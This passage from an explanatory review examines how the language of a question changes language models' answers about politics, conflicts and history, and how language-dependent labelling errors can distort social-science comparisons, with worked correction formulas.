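| 2 | Had models complete phrases typical of state media | That the models have probably seen the text | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 |
| 3 | Trained a model further on state-scripted news | That such text can cause more favourable answers | Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 |
| 4 and 5 | Asked the same questions in Chinese and English | That the question's language changes the answer, but not why | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 |
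| 6 | Compared 37 countries with different levels of press freedom | A correlation | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 |

The researchers call all of these models "essentially retired" in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. They have since repeated studies 2, 4 and 6 on newer models and published the results on the project's website.

For the first study, researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then searched for similar text in CulturaX, a training set built from Common Crawl. They counted a document as a match if its similarity to one of the articles, based on shared five-word sequences, was at least 0.2. At a similarity of 0.2, two documents of equal length share roughly a fifth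 of their sequences.

About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of this text.

When the researchers searched for text copied from each source, state media had 12 times as many matches as Chinese Wikipedia. The paper also reports a figure of 41 times, but that comparison is less fair because it counts state media by copied text and Wikipedia only by web address, which misses the many sites that copy Wikipedia.

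Developers of commercial models might filter such text out, so the second study tested whether those models had been trained on it. The researchers chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state media and 1,000 that were typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced a near copy of the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, at least as large a share as of the other phrases.

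Newer models complete more of the phrases, according to the project's *Memorization Evidence* page, but how many more is uncertain because the test changed. The researchers let the newer models write up to 256 tokens instead of 64 and counted a match anywhere in the reply, which gave them more chances to match. They also told the newer models to continue the text without comment. These changes matter less when comparing phrases within each model, where state media phrases were still completed more often than ordinary ones.

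### Training a model on scripted news

Having seen a text does not mean that it affects a model's answers. To test this, Waight and colleagues continued the training of Llama 2 13B, which had learned very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with up to 64,000 additional Chinese documents:

- news articles scripted by the government
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, date and length
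- ordinary web text from CulturaX, matched only by length

The researchers then trained every version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had not been trained on the Chinese documents. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change.

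When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web text both said yes. The version trained on unscripted state media said no and described a hybrid system, and the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

Scripted news had a larger effect than other state-controlled news on the same topics, so the subject matter alone does not explain the change. But all three sets, including the ordinary web text, made the answers more favourable. Removing all the scripted news would therefore probably leave some of the difference between a model's Chinese and English answers.

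The effect was strongest when the question was in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese. There was some effect in English too. This fits Gaber and colleagues' finding that models transfer little between languages with no tokens in common.

The experiment shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed those of commercial models. The scripted articles came near the end of Llama 2's training, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. In a commercial model's training data, such articles are normally scattered among trillions of other tokens. The researchers found similar results with Llama 3.1 but have not repeated the experiment on a current model.

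### Asking about China in Chinese and English

If state media influences commercial models in the same way, the models' answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In study 4, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to 70 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. The researchers translated one answer in each pair so that the assistants could not tell which language each answer came from. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

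The researchers then asked 828 questions about six countries and had language models judge the answers. For questions about China, the Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. In both families, the percentage was higher for the larger model. Many failures to recall a fact across languages become less common as models grow, but a model that has learned Chinese sources better may also reproduce their point of view more faithfully.

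Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, while their answers about the United Kingdom and the United States showed no clear pattern. The same preference for China appeared in Study 5, which used real users' questions from ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. A slight but consistent difference in tone could produce a figure of 88%. The judges also did not check whether either answer was accurate, so the results do not show how many of the differences involve false statements.

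The pattern persists in newer models. All nine models on the *Model Audit* page, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese. This time, a panel of six models judged the answers. The researchers also left out questions that a model refused in either language. The original study had included most refusals, which usually lost the comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each refused more than a fifth of the questions, so their results cover fewer questions.

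The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese and English answers was one of the less informative ones. Its Chinese answer about China was more favourable in 59% of comparisons, not far above chance, because its English answers were already very favourable. In English, it described the political system as "whole-process people's democracy", a phrase the Chinese government uses. The *Cross-Model Audit* compared models within each language and ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both.

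### Press freedom in 37 countries

Study 6 extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language. Models answered about 134 political questions per country in both that language and English. The lower a country scored on the World Press Freedom Index, the more often the answer in the local language was more favourable to the country's government, leaders or institutions than the English one. In countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the local one was more critical.

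To check whether certain languages simply produced a more positive tone, the researchers asked about China and the United States in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear. The original pattern held when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, and it also appears in newer models. The *Cross-National Audit* page explains that these repeats again excluded refusals, which made up 2.5% of answers for GPT-5.5 and 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

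Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, so the correlation does not prove that state control of the media is the cause. People may write approvingly about their government because they support it, or avoid criticism because it is dangerous. This self-censorship is also a form of state influence, but removing official articles from the training text would not fix it.

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models' answers about Russia and Ukraine in different languages with data on the countries where those languages are spoken. Pro-Russian answers correlated positively with favourable public opinion of Russia (about 0.58) and negatively with aid to Ukraine (about −0.70). The answers could reflect state media, public opinion or both, and these explanations are hard to separate because each influences the other.

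Official text can also make an answer more useful. In a smaller test, Waight and colleagues found signs that national public health information influences what models say about vaccine schedules. These schedules differ between countries, and a parent who asks in a language spoken mainly in one country will usually want that country's schedule.

### Death tolls from air strikes

Casualty figures offer a clearer test of factual errors. For *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how many people died in each of 50 Israeli air strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish air strikes on Kurds. They asked about the Israeli strikes in Hebrew and Arabic and the Turkish strikes in Turkish and Kurdish, and repeated each question 50 times per language.

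The paper reports death tolls that were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with uncertainties of 11 and 12 points. However, its formula divides the difference by the average of the two figures:

difference = (figure in targeted group's language − figure in attacker's language) ÷ average of the two figures

If the Arabic figure is 117 and the Hebrew figure is 83, this formula gives a difference of 34%, but 83 is only 29% lower than 117. Saying "34% lower" somewhat overstates the gap, though it is still large.

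GPT-3.5 was also more likely in the attacker's language to deny that a strike had happened or to describe another event. It did so 50 times in Hebrew but 7 times in Arabic, and 52 times in Turkish but never in Kurdish. Some of the Turkish answers instead described the killing of 13 Turkish captives in a cave.

Steinert and Kazenwadel found that GPT-3.5's death tolls were not higher in Arabic than in Hebrew mainly because it had learned different tolls from the news in each language. They checked Arabic news reports from the days after each strike, which agreed well with an academic database based on international media. GPT-3.5's figures in both languages were higher than those in the news reports, so the lower Hebrew figures were, on average, closer to the reported tolls.

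They suggest that the model confused the death tolls of little-known strikes with those of deadlier, more famous ones, or with the total for a whole conflict. The famous attacks differ by language, so the mistakes do too. They could not check Hebrew or Kurdish news in the same way. In Turkish, they found a death toll for only one of the 50 strikes, which may explain the evasive answers.

The answers also differed in emphasis. When the researchers asked what had happened in a strike, the Arabic answers mentioned civilian casualties more than twice as often as the Hebrew answers, and mentioned children being killed six times as often. The Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often. Either description could be accurate for a given strike, so these counts are weaker evidence of error than the differences in death tolls.

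GPT-4 showed the same pattern on ten strikes per conflict, although it gave fewer exact figures. Both models are now very old. A newer model with web search could look up a particular strike, and its answer would then depend on the documents it found.

### Disputed inventions

Some historical questions are genuinely disputed, and a model should report the dispute. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models in 12 languages about 21 inventions and discoveries that people in different countries credit to different inventors. They collected about 75,900 answers in June 2026 from models including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

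Each inventor had an associated language, usually that of the country that claims the invention. The table shows how often answers named the inventor.

| Inventor | Invention | Associated language | Named in that language (%) | Named in other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85 | 48 |
| Bi Sheng | Movable type | Chinese | 98 | 79 |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 81 | 66 |
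| Philipp Reis | Telephone | German | 65 | 51 |
| Choe Yun-ui | Movable type | Korean | 71 | 59 |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89 | 83 |
| Wright brothers | Aeroplane | English | 99 | 98 |
| Isaac Newton | Calculus | English | 100 | 100 |

Overall, asking in the language associated with an inventor multiplied the odds that the answer mentioned that inventor by 1.80. An inventor who appeared in half of the answers in other languages would appear in about 64% of those in the associated language. The effect was probably larger for questions as people normally ask them. More than four-fifths of the questions named two candidates, as in "Who invented the radio, Popov or Marconi?", and a model is likely to repeat a name from the question. For open questions such as "Who invented the radio?", the odds tripled, which would raise 50% to about 75%.

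A model can mention a person without crediting them with the invention. Only 4.6% of all answers, and 0.8% of those about radio, presented one person as the undisputed inventor. Language mostly changed which rivals an answer included, rather than whether it included any, so the paper's description of a model that answers "Popov" in Russian and "passes over him in English" exaggerates the contrast.

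Still, leaving out a rival can mislead. Answers about insulin presented one inventor as undisputed 23.6% of the time, and answers about the liquid-fuel rocket did so 16.2% of the time. In both cases, one inventor is much better known in English than the others. Open questions produced answers with one undisputed inventor 11.2% of the time, compared with 3.1% for questions that named two candidates.

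Two other models read the answers and recorded the names. They agreed on 98.4% of these decisions, but both might recognise "Попов" in a Russian answer more reliably than a transliteration in a Korean one. This cannot explain the whole effect, which was smaller but still clear for inventors whose associated language uses the Latin alphabet (odds 1.49 times as high).

Guey and colleagues link the effect to how countries commemorate their inventors, for example with holidays, statues and banknotes. The effect was stronger for inventors with more of these, but Choe Yun-ui had none and still gained 11 points in Korean. The length of an inventor's Wikipedia article in each language explained little of the effect. The most likely cause is how often and how prominently other text in a language connects the inventor's name with the invention, but nobody has measured this in the models' training text.

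### False claims about Ukraine and Taiwan

In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) describes how the research project Policy Genome asked six chatbots about Russia's war in Ukraine in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions included whether Ukraine had staged the massacre in Bucha and whether it had secret bioweapon laboratories. DeepSeek endorsed Russian propaganda in 29% of its Russian answers, and according to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, another 14% were misleading.

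There were only seven questions, so these figures represent two answers and one answer. Samokhodskyi's examples from DeepSeek concern its terms and justifications, such as calling Ukraine's Maidan revolution a "coup" and the invasion a "special military operation" for "denazification". Samokhodskyi calls DeepSeek entirely accurate in English and Ukrainian, while Nilsson-Julien says most of its answers in those languages were fully or partially accurate.

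The Russian chatbot Alice endorsed propaganda in six of its seven answers in Russian and refused six of the seven questions in English. Once, it began a truthful English answer about Bucha and then replaced it with a refusal. The model had evidently produced the right answer, which suggests that a filter on the chatbot's output removed it. Alice's results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of training text.

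ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86% to 95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda. In 5% to 19% of cases, they presented what Samokhodskyi considers an established fact as a matter of perspective, for instance when asked who provoked the war. The project's method page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, says the test does not aim to "infer causality". Seven questions are too few to support Samokhodskyi's later conclusion that the results suggest a structural problem.

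*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a larger test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about ten false claims that favour China. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. Typical phrases of Chinese propaganda, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", appeared in 18% of Mandarin answers and 7% of English ones, a larger proportional gap than for the false claims.

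The gap was reversed for ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi, which repeated more false claims in English. Each chatbot received only 20 ordinary questions per language, so differences for a single chatbot are uncertain. Meta AI, for example, repeated false claims in two answers in English (10%) and five in Mandarin (25%).

Many of these errors may come from web search rather than stored knowledge. When asked in Mandarin whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot answered yes and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. When asked in English, it found no credible evidence of one. Better training text might not prevent such errors if the search still returned the same article.

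### Questions with similar answers in every language

For many other questions, language makes little difference to the answer. *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (Piper, 2025) compared answers to 15 questions about values and personal advice, based on the World Values Survey. Human translators put the questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 answered each question three times per language, which helped separate the effect of language from ordinary variation.

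Most answers were very similar. In every language, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's or that men make better leaders. They also told a woman whose husband had hit her that it was not her fault. The answers were still not neutral, because many people in the countries where these languages are spoken would disagree with them about gender roles.

The clearest exception was DeepSeek's advice to someone who wanted to attend a protest despite a sister's objections. The advice was supportive in English, but in Chinese it also discouraged the user from going. GPT-4o did not do this in Chinese, so the language alone does not explain the difference.

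Another difference is a poor example of cultural influence. Asked which qualities children should learn, GPT-4o emphasised good manners and hard work in Chinese and tolerance in English, but DeepSeek consistently put tolerance first in Chinese. Piper concludes that such differences are often random.

Piper's results are compatible with those of Waight and colleagues. Only a few of Piper's 15 questions touched on politics, and none tested how a model describes a particular country's leaders. Three runs per language are also too few to reveal the small differences in tone that hundreds of paired comparisons can detect. Both studies included GPT-4o, so the same model can give nearly the same advice about a family problem in Chinese and English while describing the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese.

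Results from political questionnaires fall between these two. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models' positions shifted with the language but generally stayed in the same broad ideological region. Rewording the questions changed the size of the shifts, and sometimes their direction, so testing only one wording can give a misleading picture of how language affects a model's politics.

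Some models may answer consistently across languages because they reason in English. Piper noticed Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing this in its chat window before it replied in the user's language. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), which had models score how the power of the state and of society changed over countries' histories, found that translating the prompts for five countries had little effect on the scores. The models often still wrote their reasoning and summaries of key events in English. They may therefore have relied on the same English-language sources each time, which would make their answers consistent but not more balanced.

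## Judging causes, and drawing conclusions from texts in several languages

Many factual questions are about why something happened or who was responsible. To answer them, a model has to judge how events are connected, and texts in different languages may present the same connection differently. A wrong judgement affects one answer, but the problem is larger when a researcher has a model read thousands of reports and counts the results, because errors that are more common in one language can look like a real difference between countries.

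### Causal chains in Chinese and English

*Under the Shadow of Babel* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the order of cause and effect matters more in Chinese than in English. Its dataset, BICAUSE, has 400 chains of three everyday events in matching Chinese and English versions. One English chain reads "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", and the model has to give the final result of the toaster heating. The effect-first version reads "Aroma spreads, due to bread toasts, which originates from toaster heats".

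The researchers focused on Qwen1.5-1.8B, a model with 1.8 billion parameters. When the effect came first, its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 76.8% in Chinese, but only from 91.0% to 88.5% in English. They argue that Chinese text usually puts the cause first, while English text often uses either order, so the model learned to associate the start of a Chinese sentence with the cause. They connect this to linguistic relativity, the theory that the language people speak influences how they think.

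The paper's appendix gives the accuracy of seven other models, and most of those results do not fit this explanation.

| Model | Chinese, cause first (%) | Chinese, effect first (%) | English, cause first (%) | English, effect first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 91.2 | 76.8 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 93.5 | 95.5 | 93.2 | 95.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 91.8 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 90.5 |
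| Qwen1.5 72B | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.5 | 81.5 | 95.8 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.8 | 53.2 | 61.0 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.8 | 61.8 | 27.0 | 63.8 |

The four larger Qwen models did slightly better on effect-first Chinese than on cause-first Chinese. If Chinese text taught models to reason differently about causes, the gap should not disappear at 7 billion parameters in the same model family. More likely, the smallest model had not properly learned an uncommon sentence pattern. Mistral 7B also lost 7 points, and it was already weaker in Chinese. The Llama results are hard to explain with either account. Llama 3.2 3B scored 27.0% on cause-first English and 63.8% on effect-first English, so the format of the test may matter as much as the order of events.

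That format also allows a shortcut. In a cause-first chain, the right answer is always the last event, so a model can score well by repeating the end of the chain. The effect-first version removes this shortcut, which may explain some of the small model's loss.

Wang and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. In cause-first Chinese, Qwen1.5-1.8B put the most attention on the cause, while in English it spread attention more evenly. In effect-first Chinese, it focused on the effect at the start of the sentence. The 7B model's attention also shifted with the order of events, especially in Chinese, yet its accuracy rose. A shift in attention is therefore not enough to cause errors. The researchers did not test whether altering the attention would change the answers.

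BICAUSE supports the claim that a small model can have trouble with a causal sentence pattern that is rare in one language, but the paper makes a broader claim. BICAUSE covers only two languages and very old models. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes cause-and-effect questions in Bengali, Hindi and Malayalam. Some present two sentences that join the same two events in opposite orders and ask which is more likely. Running questions like these on current models, with separate scores for each language and order, would better test the broader claim.

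### Causal wording in English

Wording can change a causal judgement even within one language. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) took 276 cause-and-effect pairs from English discussions of climate change. They had nine models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1, write out the steps linking each cause to its effect. The models then answered yes-or-no questions about neighbouring steps in two wordings with the same meaning, "Does X cause Y?" and "Is Y caused by X?".

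Disagreement between the two wordings was between 0.09 and 0.24 on two measures that run from 0 to 1. It rose to between 0.25 and 0.51 when the researchers reversed each pair and asked whether the effect had produced the cause. The models answered yes to about half of the reversed pairs. Some of those answers are reasonable, since warming melts ice and melting ice also leads to warming.

Each model answered each question only once, so ordinary variation between replies probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Still, the result matters when comparing languages, because a translator may have to change the voice or word order of a causal question.

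Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, varied the text instead of the question. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, generally identified causes better when the text used words such as "because" or "therefore" than when it used "trigger" or "lead to". Some models did much worse when the effect came before the cause, especially with the less explicit words. Models also did worse when other text separated the cause from the effect. In one example, the text mentions snow clearing, changed bus routes and careful pedestrians between heavy snow and a traffic jam. According to the paper, a model is likely to pick one of these events as the cause.

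These results show that models do worse on less explicit texts. They do not support Wu and colleagues' much stronger conclusion that language models cannot identify causes at all. The results also suggest a problem for comparisons between languages. If journalists in one language leave causes implicit more often, a model will find fewer causal claims there, even if it reads both languages equally well.

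### Beliefs, blame and reasons

A model may also disregard the text and answer from what it learned in training. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on 80 questions whose text contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The models gave the answer that the text supports only 35% to 53% of the time, but a probe trained on their activations recovered that answer at least 96.9% of the time. As with the true and false claims that Ahmad and colleagues tested, a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the information.

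A model used to record what reports claim about a conflict may have learned a different account of that conflict from its training text in each language. Its labels could then drift towards the account it learned in a report's language and away from what the report says.

Language models judge blame differently from people, even in a study that doesn't compare languages. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the judgements of 32 models with those of humans on how responsible people were for an outcome and how much blame they deserved. The models matched the human rating 43.1% of the time for responsibility and 39.8% for blame. Grok 4.3 did best on blame, at 60.0%, and its ranking of who deserved more blame had a correlation of 0.70 with the human ranking. It was better at judging who was more to blame than how much blame they deserved. A test in several languages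 should score these two abilities separately, because changing the language could make a model harsher without changing whom it blames most.

Even matching answers can rest on different reasoning. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compares the reasoning that six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, write in seven languages when they answer the same question correctly.

### Labelling large collections of text

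Social scientists use language models to label more news articles, speeches and official records than a team of people could read. They first write a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for borderline cases. The model receives the codebook with each text and returns a label, such as "blames drought" or "does not blame drought". The researchers then count the labels or use them in a regression.

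Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with three human coders and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the models agreed with the human coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. The models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the coders. When a model and a person label a text differently, the cause may therefore be an ambiguous text or codebook rather than an error by the model.

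A model's labels can match human labels well on average but less well in some languages. In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) had three GPT models label tweets as positive, neutral or negative and compared the labels with those of human annotators. They scored the models by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The table compares the best of the three GPT models with the best model earlier researchers had built for each set of tweets.

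| Language | Best GPT model (F1) | Best purpose-built model (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.746 | 0.610 |
| English | 0.685 | 0.677 |
| Hausa | 0.682 | 0.826 |
| Yoruba | 0.681 | 0.800 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.661 | 0.726 |
| Amharic | 0.646 | 0.640 |
| Igbo | 0.622 | 0.830 |
| Swahili | 0.560 | 0.657 |
| Twi | 0.505 | 0.675 |
| Tsonga | 0.448 | 0.607 |

The tweets differ from language to language, so some sets may be harder. Both kinds of model did badly in Tsonga, for example. Igbo is better evidence of a weakness in GPT, because the purpose-built model had its highest score there and GPT scored 0.21 lower. These GPT models are very old, and current ones probably do better.

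The size of the problem depends on the task. *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* found that GPT-4 was better than human coders at identifying a politician's party from a single post, in every language and all 11 countries tested. In *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025), a system that used GPT-3.5 matched Spanish and French articles to particular disasters, with precision and recall above 90% for most types of disaster. A claim that one event caused another may lack the concrete clues, such as names, places and dates, that help identify a party or an earthquake in a text.

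Results vary more for other tasks. *Leveraging Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Policy Topic Classification* (2024) describes a tool that sorts political texts by topic in nine languages. The tool's F1 score was above 0.75 for 24 of 41 combinations of language and type of text, and above 0.90 for six. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), the best model's agreement score with human annotators was 0.794, compared with 0.872 among the annotators themselves.

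Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *Universal NER v2*, gave three models the same instructions that human annotators received for marking the people, places and organisations in a text. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached an average F1 of 0.497, compared with 0.741 between humans. The models did much worse in some languages, especially low-resource ones. If a model misses more in one language than in another, its counts for the two are not comparable.

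### A difference that does not exist

The following example uses invented numbers. A researcher uses a language model to measure how often news reports blame drought for a conflict in two regions, one with an English-language press and one with a press in another language. In both regions, 30% of the reports blame drought. The model detects 90% of these reports in English and 60% in the other language, perhaps because it does not recognise some of the terms. In both languages, it also wrongly labels 5% of the remaining reports as blaming drought.

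reported share = detection rate × true share + false alarm rate × (1 − true share)

English: 0.90 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 30.5%

Other language: 0.60 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 21.5%

The model's figures for the two languages differ by 9 points, although the true figures are the same. The English figure is almost right only because the missed claims (3 points) and the false alarms (3.5 points) nearly cancel out. In the other language, the missed claims amount to 12 points.

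A check of overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. The model labels 93.5% of the English reports correctly and 84.5% of the others, so the researcher could truthfully report an average accuracy of 89%.

Collecting more reports does not help either. The table gives the range in which the measured difference would normally fall.

| Reports per region | Expected difference (points) | 95% range (points) |
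|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | −3 to 21 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 5 to 13 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 7.8 to 10.2 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 8.6 to 9.4 |

A larger collection reduces random variation, but the model still misses the same share of claims. The researcher would probably conclude from 100 reports per region that the data show no clear difference, but with 10,000 would be almost certain of a difference that does not exist.

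### What the gap can be mistaken for

In the example, each region has its own language, so the researcher can't use the labels to separate an effect of language from an effect of region. The researcher might attribute the 9 points to press freedom, government policy or the severity of the drought. The same error can arise within one region. If its newspapers publish in English and its radio stations broadcast in the other language, newspapers will seem more likely than radio stations to blame drought.

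It can also produce a false trend. Suppose English reports grow from 20% to 80% of a region's coverage while the true share of claims blaming drought stays at 30%. The measured share still rises from 23.3% to 28.7%.

Comparing each region with its own past removes a constant error, but not all of the distortion. Suppose a new policy raises the true share from 30% to 40% in both regions. The reported share rises by 8.5 points in English and 5.5 points in the other language, because the model registers only part of any change:

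reported change = true change × (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The policy would seem to work better in the English-speaking region. A regression with a separate baseline for each region would produce the same error.

Changing models partway through a project can also create a false trend. Rathje and colleagues found that newer GPT versions were more likely to label Turkish tweets as not offensive. A researcher who switched to a newer version could therefore wrongly conclude that Turkish users had become more polite.

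*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) gives an example of errors that vary with a country's characteristics, although it studied predictions about people instead of labels for texts. For three of the four models, the errors were much larger in countries with lower incomes, less development and less internet access. All four predicted a link between income and life satisfaction that was nearly the same in every country. In survey data, that link is much stronger in less developed countries, so a study that relied on the predictions would miss this difference.

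Conclusions drawn from model-labelled data are often wrong even when language is not the issue. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 2,361 hypotheses with labels from 18 models and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and smaller ones about half the time. Most often, the model's labels hid a real effect, as random labelling errors usually do. Errors that are more frequent in one group than another can also create a difference where none exists.

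### Correcting the shares

If the researcher knows the model's error rates, the formula for the reported share can be turned around. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

English: (30.5% − 5%) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 30%

Other language: (21.5% − 5%) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05) = 30%

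To estimate the error rates, the researcher has people label a random sample of reports in each language and compares their labels with the model's. The researcher must calculate the rates separately for each language. If the two samples were combined, the detection rate would be 75%. The corrected shares would then be 36.4% for English and 23.6% for the other language, and the false difference would grow from 9 points to almost 13.

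The correction is only as accurate as the estimated rates. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used the correction to compare two conditions of an experiment, with 48 hand-labelled cases in each. The corrected difference could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 points, so the study could not determine which condition scored higher.

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the model's labels to adjust them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a refined version:

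estimate = human share in sample + λ × (model's share in all texts − model's share in sample)

λ is a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose that, in the hand-labelled sample, people find that 32% of reports blame drought and the model finds 23%. In the whole collection, the model finds 21.5%. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly too many drought claims, and with λ = 1 the estimate is 32% + (21.5% − 23%) = 30.5%.

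The next table gives each method's 95% margin of error for the difference between the regions in the drought example, assuming the model has labelled a very large number of reports.

| Method | 200 hand-labelled reports per language | 2,000 hand-labelled reports per language |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±9.0 points | ±2.8 points |
| Correction with error rates | ±9.1 points | ±2.9 points |
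| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.1 points | ±1.9 points |

Correcting with error rates is no more precise here than using the human labels alone, because the method uses the sample only to estimate the error rates and ignores the share of drought claims that people found in it. Prediction-powered inference uses both the error rates and that share, so the model's labels make its estimate somewhat more precise. But with 200 reports per language, even its margin of error is two-thirds the size of the false difference.

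*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5% to 10% of a collection. A percentage can be misleading because precision depends mostly on how many texts are labelled in each language. Five percent of 1,000 reports is 50, about as many as in the study whose results could not distinguish its two conditions.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) notes that researchers have no formula for predicting when a correction will be better than collecting more expert labels. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections brought false positives down to the expected rate but raised by up to 60 percentage points the share of real effects that a study missed. With as few as 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%.

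Corrections also exist for regressions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free software for both prediction-powered inference and a related method, design-based supervised learning. The second method accounts for each text's chance of entering the hand-labelled sample, so researchers can deliberately include more texts from a small language group. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), the precision of such corrections also depends on whether researchers keep the model's probability for each label or only its top choice.

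### What the hand-labelled sample must be like

The sample used to estimate error rates has to resemble the texts to which the correction is applied. Error rates from newspaper articles may not apply to radio transcripts in the same language, and rates from one period may not apply to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that reusing error rates in a new setting assumes that they stay the same. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), error rates from a convenient sample of social media posts will give a wrong correction if the most widely seen posts are also the hardest to label.

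Rare claims need particular care. If only 1% of reports blamed drought, the model in the example would label 5.9% of the English reports and 5.6% of those in the other language as blaming it, and more than four-fifths of these labels would be false alarms. The gap in detection would then have little effect on the comparison between languages, but even a small difference in false-alarm rates would distort it.

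The correction also becomes unstable when the model barely distinguishes the two categories. With a detection rate of 15% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the formula divides by 0.10, so an error of 1 point in the reported share becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected share. If the reported share falls below the estimated false alarm rate, the corrected share is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula to estimate how often pairs of reviewers made similar comments, set such results to zero. It also recalculated each estimate 10,000 times with different plausible error rates, so its margins of error include the uncertainty in those rates.

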